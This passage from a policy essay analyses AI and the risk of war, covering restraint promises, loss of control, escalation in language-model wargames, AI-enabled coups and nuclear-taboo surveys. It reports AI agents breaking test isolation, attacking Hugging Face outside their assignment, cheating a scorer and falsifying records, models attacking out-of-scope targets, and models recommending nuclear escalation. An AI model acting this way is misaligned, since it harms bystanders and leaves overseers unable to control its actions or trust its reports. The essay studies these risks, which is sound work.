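Even with the penalty of 100, the rival can't tell which kind of state it is facing, because both kinds make the promise and keep it. No signal in the basic game can separate the two, because the aggressive state can always copy the restrained one's signal and, once it has its advantage, either dominate or keep its word, whichever is better for it. Copying gets it at least zero, which is better than the −20 it would get by staying silent.

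Patell and Guest get a separation by also assuming that an aggressive state dreads leaving its lead unused, perhaps because the rival might catch up and become a danger. Suppose this dread lowers its payoff by 25 and the penalty is 130. If it promises and then dominates, it gets 100 − 130 = −30, and if it promises and keeps its word, it gets −25. Refusing to promise leads to an immediate war, which gives it −20, so it refuses, which reveals that it is aggressive. The restrained state promises and gets zero. For the separation to hold, the penalty must be at least 120, the value of dominance plus the loss from war, and the dread must be at least 20.

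This is a strong assumption, because the aggressive state has to prefer war today to holding an unused lead. If a milder dread leaves the state worse off by 10, it will still make the promise, but the penalty needed to keep the state from breaking it rises from 100 to 110. In practice the penalty matters more than the separation, because a rival that is sure of the penalty doesn't need to know what the other government secretly wants. Nor does it need to worry about a change of leaders, provided the new ones don't value dominance at more than 100.

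### Where could a large enough penalty come from?

The penalty for breaking a promise usually comes from public opinion, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain by it. Other governments normally punish a state that cheats by treating it worse in later dealings, but a state with overwhelming power could ignore that. Some penalty would remain, since a leader may find it more pleasant to be rich and respected than to rule the world as a tyrant.

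American law could add to the penalty. Under the War Powers Resolution, presidents who use force without prior approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days. But the executive branch has claimed that its 2011 air strikes in Libya didn't amount to "hostilities", and that its 2018 strikes in Syria didn't amount to war in the constitutional sense. Patell and Guest suggest requiring presidents to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. Such a law would need careful wording to cover AI attacks, which might involve no soldiers and end within hours. One earlier bill covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week.

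They also propose changing the rules for Special Access Programs, which cover the Pentagon's most secret weapons. The Secretary of Defense can exempt a programme from normal reporting, so that only a few senior members of Congress and their staff learn of it. Congress could forbid this exemption for weapons developed with AI. The government could also appoint commanders with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. Laws are probably more useful than appointments against the type shift problem because they outlast the people who passed them, although a later Congress can repeal them. With any of these reforms, a rival might see new rules for AI weapons as a sign that the weapons are coming.

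Regular diplomacy wouldn't raise the penalty much, but it could help Washington find out whether anyone believes its promise. Without it, Washington might not learn that a rival disbelieved the promise until the rival attacked.

### Taking the option away

A state could also try to make trampling impossible, so that its intentions no longer matter. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. They discuss several such measures, along with deposits and penalties big enough to have a similar effect, and find serious problems with all of them.

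**AI that refuses.** Developers write model specifications, which set out how an AI should behave, and train the AI to follow them. The United States could require these specifications to include respect for sovereignty, so that its AI would refuse to help violate another country's. But users regularly trick models into doing what developers trained them not to do. Anyone with the model weights can also cheaply remove the refusals by further training, and a government might well have the weights. A rival would therefore have to check that the model refuses and that nobody has altered it since.

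It would also have to be sure that the United States has no secret model without the restriction. Proving that no such model exists would be hard, and might require the United States to let others track large amounts of its computing power. The United States would hardly welcome that, for the same reasons that make AI so difficult to inspect under an arms control treaty.

The rule would also have to carry over to successor models, which AI systems help to build. Developers could train each model to refuse to work on a successor that lacks the rule, but nobody knows how to make a rule survive many generations this way. A technique that did so would also be dangerous, because it could make a bad rule permanent just as well as a good one, and engineers need to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong.

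**Hardware limits.** Mechanisms on the hardware that runs an AI could stop it from acquiring particularly threatening abilities, though the technology may still be several years away. Even if it worked, an AI that had never learned to attack a network might still help scientists with research that leads to a new weapon, and the weapon would work without the AI. Blocking all such research would mean giving up much of a powerful AI's value.

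**Assets held abroad.** The United States could give a third party something valuable that it would lose if it broke its promise. If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break the promise. Computer chips might avoid this problem, because a foreign country could house them indefinitely while Americans kept using them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

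The size of the deposit is hard to set, because an amount that Congress would accept today could be trivial once AI has made the country much richer. Patell and Guest speculatively suggest depositing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A dominant state might also take its deposit back by force. This would be harder if the host were ready to destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack, because the United States would have to strike two places at once.

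**Weapons that fire only in response.** In the 1980s, Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. A shield might, for example, fire only after its sensors detect an attack. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised firing, but these constrain individual officers, not the state that owns the weapons. A shield's owner could fool its sensors with a fake attack to unlock it, and an enemy could disguise a real attack to keep it locked. Shields would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal, or the owner could attack with its other weapons.

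A simpler limit may be easier to trust. A missile could disable itself when it enters the rival's airspace, which requires it only to detect its location, not to determine who started the war. This limit works less well for an AI that finds software flaws, because an attack on a railway's computers doesn't have to pass through the rival's airspace.

An automatic penalty system could detect an American first strike and then cut the power to important American military data centres. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a participant reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But an enemy would want to fake an American attack instead of hiding its own, since a convincing fake would switch off American defences. An override would be needed to stop a false alarm, but a dominant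 state might use it to escape the penalty. The United States might also build new AI systems that aren't connected to the power switch.

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to the last three measures today, and say it is far from obvious that the country should. They have in mind a future in which preventive war looks close and governments are willing to consider drastic steps.

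### How much reassurance is enough?

Most of these difficulties come from a worst case in which the rival is sure both that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. Patell and Guest argue that a real government would probably be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and what the United States would do with it. Partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war.

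Suppose the rival still loses 20 from war and 100 from being trampled. If it is certain of the American advantage, it tolerates up to a 20% chance of abuse. If it thinks the advantage only 50% likely, it tolerates up to 40%. Now suppose that new laws, public promises and years of diplomacy lower its estimate of that chance from 50% to 35%. The doubtful rival no longer attacks, but the certain one still does.

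The promise may not have to last forever either. If the rival expects to catch up within two years, it needs to trust the United States only until then, and the 5% yearly risk of an aggressive government adds up to about 10% over that time. A deposit returned two years after the United States reached some agreed level of AI would cover roughly the right period.

However, partial reassurance works because the rival doubts that the United States will gain an advantage, and that doubt is likely to fade as AI improves. If the rival's estimate of the chance of an American advantage rises from 50% to 90%, the risk of abuse that it will tolerate falls from 40% to about 22%. A promise that was once good enough could therefore become inadequate without anyone breaking it. The United States would have to keep adding to its guarantees as its AI got stronger, which is when an aggressive government would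 be least willing to do so.

Mazarr expects less of promises. In his Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would exchange promises about attacks on AI projects, not about the use of the AI those projects produce. He also wants the United States to show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that other countries don't conclude that it intends to subjugate them. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and sees the promises as a basis for further steps, such as working together to stop terrorists from making biological weapons with AI.

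His plan relies mainly on resilience, which does reduce the amount of trust a country needs. If a rival could protect itself well enough that an American attempt at domination would do it 50 units of harm instead of 100, it would tolerate twice the risk of one. But American resilience mainly reassures Americans. For China to feel safer, China would have to become more resilient too, and the US government would have to accept that.

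In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue for restraint in a broader sense. They want the United States to take on fewer military commitments and concentrate on the economic foundations of AI, such as chips, data and energy. They don't regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat, because nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure. They think a gap between the two countries matters only if it is large enough to endanger that security. They also criticise the overseas raids and threats to seize territory in the first year of President Trump's second term.

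Lonergan and Jensen's strategy includes no pledge about AI, but it could make one more believable. A country that had spent years avoiding foreign wars would look less likely to start one with its AI, whereas raids and territorial threats make it look more likely to. But avoiding wars would be an ambiguous gesture of the kind Yoder describes, because a rival might think the United States was only saving money. Lonergan and Jensen also expect AI to let the American military replace people with machines, and a smaller army with many more autonomous weapons might not look restrained to Beijing. Their confidence in nuclear deterrence also depends on ruling out the case that worries Patell and Guest most, in which a rival fears that AI will make its nuclear weapons useless.

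Hendrycks and Khoja think no state can rely on a rival's promises about superintelligence, so they favour threatening sabotage. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks that states might build trust deliberately. Patell and Guest's own game largely supports Hendrycks and Khoja in the worst case, since nobody has found a believable penalty as large as the prize. In the more likely case, where the rival has doubts, Hendrycks and Khoja's claim is too strong, because a rival can hold back without fully trusting anyone.

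The two sides are closer on verification. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to check where AI chips are and to inspect data centres with the help of AI, and a promise of restraint would need much the same checks. They expect governments to accept such intrusion only under pressure, so they think the threat of sabotage has to come first. Patell and Guest's argument gives the leading state a reason to accept the checks voluntarily, since it could avoid a war if its promise were believed.

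## How does the risk of losing control count against use?

A promise of restraint covers only what a government decides to do with its AI, and the AI might do something else. Loss of control means that an AI, or the people who command it, act against the intentions of the authority responsible for it. This risk gives a state a reason not to use its AI even against a rival that could not retaliate. In the comparison of gains and losses, it counts toward *E*, the expected loss from error.

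Control can fail in three ways. The AI can exceed its orders, its advice or speed can turn a crisis into a war, or the people who command it can use it against their own government. Guarding against one failure can make another worse. For example, an AI that obeyed every order would never exceed its orders, but it would also obey a general who told it to arrest the cabinet.

### When an AI exceeds its orders

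The clearest evidence comes from tests in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could break into software set up for the purpose. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a real company outside the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible, so they could score only by cheating. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway.

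The investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 transcripts, largely using AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says it noted any important removals.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested for similar behaviour in a full simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

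These results show that a capable model can attack bystanders even when no one orders it to and its only aim is to finish its task. They don't show how often this would happen in military use. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in July, so the 1,200 were a small minority. In the British tests, OpenAI's filters against dangerous cyber requests were off. A model may also behave differently when its surroundings look like an exercise. A military operator could give it access to fewer networks and have an officer approve each step.

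In other respects the tests resemble military use fairly closely. An armed force would also switch off the filters, because they would block its attacks, and would sometimes give the AI an impossible task. For example, if the rival has already repaired the railway flaw, an AI ordered to stop the trains may look for another way in, perhaps through a signalling company in a neutral country.

As an illustration, suppose the British rates did carry over. At 6.3% per operation, a state that ran ten separate operations would have about a 48% chance of at least one unordered attack. At 29.2%, it would have about a 97% chance.

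In the railway example, once the rival was about to replace its software, the expected losses from attacking were 31, against a gain of 50. Those losses included 10 from a 10% chance of an error that does 100 in harm. Replacing that 10% with the older model's 6.3% lowers the total to about 27, so the state still attacks. Using the more capable model's 29.2% raises it to just over 50, so the state should hold back. The more capable AI is therefore the worse weapon here, unless its extra skill also raises the gain.

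### Can anyone deter an AI outside human control?

Fear of retaliation normally puts some limit on a war between states. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that this limit might not hold for a powerful AI outside human control, which would have different motives and might be impossible to deter or threaten.

A threat has to endanger something its target wants to keep, such as a government's cities, armies or hold on power. Nobody knows what an escaped AI would want to keep, and if copies of it were running in several countries, destroying one might do it very little harm. For the threat to work, the AI would also have to believe that stopping would save it, but its owners would surely shut it down as soon as they could. In the earlier inequality for threats, the chance *r* of punishment after giving in would then be almost as high as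 the chance *q* of punishment for refusing, so the threat would have hardly any force.

Threatening the state that lost control of the AI wouldn't help much either, because its government would already be trying to stop the attacks. The rival may not believe this, since a government that had ordered the attacks would also claim to have lost control. Generous and his co-authors list being unable to confidently attribute an attack as a separate way for deterrence to fail, because an aggressor that doesn't expect to be identified has little to fear.

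The Hugging Face incident hints at how an AI might respond to the threat of a penalty. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. They kept cheating and put a lot of work into altering the records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Losing a test score is a much milder penalty than destruction, so this is weak evidence about deterrence. But it suggests that officers who supervise a military AI shouldn't rely only on records that the AI can access.

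Defences would still help against a runaway AI, because they don't depend on its goals. A state can repair its software and limit the computers available to the AI. But it can't negotiate peace with the AI, as it could with another government, and the damage might continue long after both governments wanted the war to end.

### Does AI advice make a crisis worse?

An AI can do harm while staying within its orders if it advises leaders to escalate or acts faster than they can think. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) studied this risk by running simulated crises with five language models. In each simulation, a single model controlled eight imaginary nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict,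 and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons.

Those models are long obsolete. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

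GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of the matches. A government that tested such a model only without deadlines would badly misjudge how it behaves in a crisis.

A side reached all-out nuclear war three times, once by Gemini's deliberate choice and twice because the game's accident rule turned a lesser step by GPT-5.2 into a full strategic attack. Under this rule, each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming more severe than the player intended, and only that player knew it was an accident. If an AI exceeded its orders in a real crisis, a rival likewise wouldn't know that the escalation was unintended. The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing is supposed to help with this.

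Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to be statistically confident of every finding, and that newer models will soon replace the ones he tested. The game's rules may matter even more, because whichever side escalated further gained territory, so a cautious player tended to lose territory.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got quite different results. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory let the models set their own aims and describe their own moves instead of choosing from a list. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned into a nuclear war only when League and Dawson told that side to settle a border dispute on its own terms. They ran just a few games, and they can't tell whether escalation comes from the models, the texts used to train them or the design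 of the game. This may not matter much for military use, because an armed force will nearly always give its AI an objective.

Human players escalate too. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that anyone could control nuclear escalation. Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites an earlier US–China crisis game in which Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

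### Playing a leader and advising one

Payne points out that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. How a model behaves when it plays a leader may therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave as an adviser.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, with different countries and wording, and asked each model to recommend one of five actions. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Most of these recommended a threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

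The 1.9% figure is a share of answers and Payne's 95% is a share of games, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. A model that chose nuclear use in 1.9% of its decisions, independently each time, would do so at least once in about 45% of games of that length. A small risk on each decision can therefore become a substantial one over a crisis that involves dozens of them.

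The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, with the options in a different order, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A president who asked twice could easily get two different recommendations. Three of the models recommended nuclear options more often when the prompt added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. The researchers had no correct answers to compare these with, so a high rate of nuclear recommendations doesn't prove the advice was bad, but a sensible adviser would at least answer the same question consistently.

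Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, think users can control these tendencies and that calls to restrict such models are premature. In a version of the game that Rivera and colleagues designed, making a small model's output less random cut its average escalation score by 48%, and asking it to consider ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57%. Elbaum and Panter tested only one model and didn't measure whether the imaginary nations achieved their aims. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2's opponents learned to count on its restraint and took advantage of it. A state that makes its AI adviser calmer may therefore weaken its own threats.

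Keeping a human in charge of a decision helps only if that person actually makes it. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials may come to carry out an AI's proposals with very little thought, which would leave the AI in charge even if the rules require a human to decide. Pressure to act quickly makes this more likely. If a rival's AI can disable an air-defence network in minutes, an officer who takes an hour to check a recommendation will be too late to act on it.

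The advice may also depend on a poor understanding of the opponent. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* describes an exercise in which an AI played Russia against NATO defence attachés in an imaginary Arctic crisis. The AI put realistic pressure on the attachés but was weak at modelling leaders' psychology and friction between institutions. Both can affect whether a real government gives in to a threat.

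### Weapons that must always work and never misfire

Armed forces have faced a version of the control problem since the first nuclear weapons. The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), calls it the always/never dilemma. A weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use and never work otherwise. Most measures that help with one requirement hurt the other. President Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington, which made retaliation more certain but gave more people the power to start a war. President Kennedy later ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks made unauthorised use harder, but a crew that never received the code couldn't fire.

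Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, which makes a weapon less certain to work but also helps to stop anyone from misusing it. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power and sent tanks into the city. Elite troops didn't storm the Russian parliament, where the opposition had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each has an 80% chance of cooperating. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 cooperate is about 1%. If AI replaces 18 of them, the chance rises to 64%. Real officers watch each other before they choose sides, so their decisions aren't independent, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer who could make it fail by refusing.

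Davidson and his co-authors identify three sources of danger:

- Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally and not to the law or the constitution.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI, and it could stay hidden until the day of the coup.
- A small group could have exclusive access to an AI that is good enough at strategy, persuasion or hacking to help it take over.

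Withholding a powerful AI by keeping it secret raises the risk of a coup. The government will let very few people use it, partly so that nobody steals the weights, and those few will have a capability that the courts, the legislature and most of the army may not know about. Giving more people access lowers that risk but makes a leak more likely.

Developers could also train the AI to refuse to help with a coup, even if the head of state ordered it. This would help with the "never" half of Feaver's dilemma, but the AI would have to judge whether an order was lawful, sometimes within minutes and with two officials claiming to be president. Commanders would worry that it might refuse a lawful order in wartime, and a government might drop a supplier whose model did so.

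Fear of a coup can push some people in a government towards restraint and others towards use. A legislature may want to keep AI out of the army because a president could misuse it. A president who distrusts the generals may want AI in the army because machines could replace the officers most likely to rebel. Nobody has staged a coup with AI, so this rests on reasoning and on the history of ordinary coups. Unlike the other dangers of losing control, a coup doesn't require the AI to make a mistake.

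### The pressure to cut corners

A state that sees all these dangers may still put its AI to use before it can trust it, because it fears that a rival will do so first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of this pressure. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
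- It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, both know this, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, so *e* is 1. The weaker team therefore drops its safety to zero and scores 0.3. The stronger team can stay in front only by keeping its safety down to 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead shrinks to 0.05, the chance of disaster rises to 95%. If the lead is still 0.2 but *e* falls to 0.5, the chance drops to 60%, because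 the weaker team would rather let a careful rival win than win dangerously itself.

More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader has a smaller lead. Information about capabilities also increases the danger. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, *n* teams each choose a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), as long as this is below 1. If every team knows every capability, the winner's safety level averages *μ*/((*n* + 1)*e*), provided *μ* is no greater than *e*. The table shows the chance of disaster when *μ* = 0.6 and *e* = 1.

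| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 85% |
| 5 | 88% | 90% |

A team that knows it is behind knows it will lose unless it takes more risk, and its rival has to respond. Teams that don't know where they stand have less reason to take as much risk. Adding a team generally makes the race more dangerous, but it can make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and enmity is low, because the winner is then likely to be more capable and can be more cautious.

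The model is about building an AI, but much the same pressure applies to using one in a war. Safety then includes the months of testing before an army connects the AI to its weapons, and the time an officer takes to approve each attack. A state only four months ahead has little time for either. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sees commercial developers already under the same pressure.

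The result on information seems to count against Kreps, who wants rivals to be able to follow each other's progress. But this model leaves out war, and her main worry is that governments will start one because they misjudge each other. Openness could make war less likely while making careless engineering more likely. The model also assumes that the teams can't negotiate and that extra safety always slows them down. But some safety work makes an AI more useful as a weapon, because one that attacks the wrong targets is of little use to commanders.

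### When the alternative is defeat

A state may accept even a large risk of losing control of an AI if it expects to lose the war without it. Suppose the state counts defeat and loss of control as equally bad, each a loss of 100. If it has an 80% chance of defeat without the AI, its expected loss is 80. If using the AI halves that chance but adds a 30% chance of losing control, its expected loss falls to 40 + 30 = 70, so it uses the AI. For a state with only a 30% chance of defeat, using the AI would raise the expected loss from 30 to 15 + 30 = 45, so it would hold back.

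This makes restraint least reliable when a state is losing. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes AI simulations in which the first use of nuclear weapons tends to come when defeat in a regional war looks imminent, well before the state is in danger of collapse. GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines in Payne's games is consistent with this. Both results come from simulations, but they suggest that a state facing an AI-armed opponent should be careful about leaving that opponent no alternative to defeat.

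The objection is weaker if losing control would be worse than losing the war. If a runaway AI would do 200 in harm, the desperate state would expect to lose 40 + 60 = 100 by using it, so it too should hold back. A country can recover from defeat, as Germany and Japan did after 1945, but might not recover from an AI that nobody could stop or bargain with. But leaders who expect to lose office or their lives after a defeat may give this difference little weight.

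### Does withholding remove the danger?

A state that withholds an AI from use as a weapon can still lose control of it, because the state still has to test the AI and practise with it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, with no war or military order involved. If accidents in testing are the main danger, the state has to run fewer tests, isolate them better or stop developing the AI.

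But this doesn't make use any safer. If the state will keep testing its AI whether or not it attacks, the risk from testing is the same either way, and each attack adds more risk. An attack also requires the state to give the AI access to weapons or an opponent's networks, which a careful test would withhold.

An accident during an attack would also be harder to explain. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and outside investigators spent several days on the evidence. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company during a military confrontation over Taiwan, Beijing might have had only hours to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered the break-in.

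## Have states and companies held back before, and did it last?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although nuclear powers have since fought, and sometimes lost, wars against enemies that had none. The United States didn't use one in Vietnam, and neither did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Fear of retaliation helps explain why the two never used nuclear weapons against each other, but it explains their restraint in these other wars less well. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, calls deterrence a wrong or incomplete explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons.

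### Nuclear weapons: a taboo or a tradition?

Many American leaders in the 1950s didn't expect this restraint. Admiral Arthur Radford, then the country's most senior military officer, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept nuclear use as soon as people could get the weapons. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, attributes the restraint to a taboo, a widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong and would have terrible or unknowable consequences. She argues that because of this taboo, options that planners once took seriously, such as battlefield use in a limited war, have become practically unthinkable.

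The taboo covers every nuclear weapon, however small. It could have been narrower, because soldiers have traditionally judged a weapon by how they use it, and a small warhead fired at a warship far out at sea might kill no civilians. Tannenwald gives much of the credit for the stricter view to the anti-nuclear movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons. The American government resisted the taboo for years because it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. The stalemate with the Soviet Union also helped the taboo develop, but only from the 1960s, when it had already begun to form.

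The political scientist T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), prefers to call this restraint a tradition. Leaders have considered using nuclear weapons several times since 1945, and their armed forces still plan and train for it, which suggests that nuclear use is not unthinkable. Paul argues that leaders held back largely because they feared for their country's reputation and didn't want to set a precedent for others. With each year of non-use, a country then had more to lose by being the first to break the tradition.

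These two explanations lead to different predictions about a weapon that a state can use secretly. A leader who thinks an attack is wrong has a reason not to order it even if nobody finds out, while one who cares only about reputation and precedent does not. Nobody can secretly destroy a city with a nuclear weapon, so we can't learn much from the nuclear record about which motive is stronger. But an AI might stop a rival's trains without revealing who sent it, and then Paul's reasons would restrain a leader much less than Tannenwald's.

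Leaders also doubted that nuclear weapons would be useful. Colin Powell, the top American officer during the 1991 Gulf War, recalls in *My American Journey* (1995) that the Secretary of Defense asked him to look into nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. His staff found that seriously damaging a single armoured division spread across the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. The war is one of four case studies in Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo*, but it is hard to tell how much the taboo influenced the decision not to use nuclear weapons, since American aircraft could destroy the same tanks with ordinary bombs.

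States have refrained from using nuclear weapons in war for more than 80 years. Smaller and more precise warheads have strained this restraint because they weaken the argument that any nuclear attack must kill huge numbers of civilians. Russia's nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine have also strained it, though Russia has not carried them out.

### Would the public object?

If people found nuclear use unthinkable, they would reject it even when it worked better than the alternative. Press, Sagan and Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013) by giving roughly 750 Americans a story about a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory in Syria. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when a conventional one was just as likely to destroy the laboratory, and about half did when the conventional strike was half as likely to work. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed mainly to fear setting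 a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies, which fits Paul's account better than Tannenwald's.

Sagan and Valentino followed this with *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), a survey experiment modelled on President Truman's choice in 1945. In the scenario, Iran has started a war with the United States, and the president can either order an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war. The researchers put this choice to a representative sample of Americans in July 2015. The sample was 620 people, according to Truthout's *Survey reveals public support for nuclear strikes*.

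In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino report that 67% of respondents preferred a conventional strike killing 100,000 civilians to the invasion, and 56% preferred a nuclear strike with the same death toll. The two versions differ only in the kind of weapon, so the 11-point gap is the best measure here of aversion to nuclear weapons as such. Raising the nuclear strike's death toll to 2 million lowered the share preferring it to 47.7%, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*.

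Even some people who preferred the invasion would have accepted the president's decision to bomb. *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (Stanford News, 2017) reports that 60% would approve of the strike that would kill 2 million.

The wish to save soldiers doesn't fully explain these answers. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, describes a version with a third option, a peace deal that would let Iran's supreme leader remain a spiritual leader without political power. Although the deal would have spared both the soldiers and the civilians, 40.3% still chose the nuclear strike, while 41.1% chose the deal. Preble attributes the support for the strike partly to a desire for revenge.

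In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) gave 2,957 American adults a similar story in 2024 and varied how many soldiers the ground war would kill. With no mention of military deaths, 13.8% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, compared with 50% when the ground war would kill 40,000 soldiers. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million civilians rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. When few soldiers were at risk, people were about as willing to kill 2 million civilians as 100,000.

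Slovic and colleagues then let everyone choose among the two strikes and the ground war. Adding the smaller strike increased total support for using nuclear weapons among people who had first seen only the larger one, but adding the larger strike hardly changed the total among those who had first seen only the smaller one (31.6% to 32.2%). This is some evidence that less destructive nuclear weapons could make the taboo easier to break.

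### Replies to the surveys

In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated a key question from the 2017 study with variations and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They found that Americans strongly believe targeting civilians is wrong, and they think a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* reports that 80% of their respondents knew that targeting civilians is a war crime. Of those who knew, 45% preferred to strike the city, compared with 72% of those who didn't.

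This is good evidence that attitudes to the law matter, but people who know the law may also differ in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. Judging by the figures, about half of the whole sample still preferred the strike. The question was about conventional bombing, so the answers are better evidence about protecting civilians than about nuclear weapons.

Another objection is that the survey questions may themselves change what people think the rules of war are. A respondent who has to choose between an invasion and a massacre may reasonably assume that both are lawful. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen's *Breaking Bad?* tests for this effect.

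The surveys do make it doubtful that voters would punish a president for breaking the taboo. Foreign publics might not object much either. Experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, found that 37% to 54% of people supported nuclear use even by a foreign country, though none of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons. This suggests that the loss of reputation Paul describes may be smaller, at least among friendly publics.

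But ordinary citizens don't order nuclear strikes, and Tannenwald finds the taboo in treaties, military policy and leaders' private moral concerns as well as in public opinion. The surveys give more reason to doubt the public as a restraint than to doubt the taboo. The public would presumably object even less to an AI attack that killed nobody directly.

### Biological weapons: a ban that one side ignored

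In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He did this before there was any treaty and without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. The following February he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. By 1973 the United States had destroyed its stockpile.

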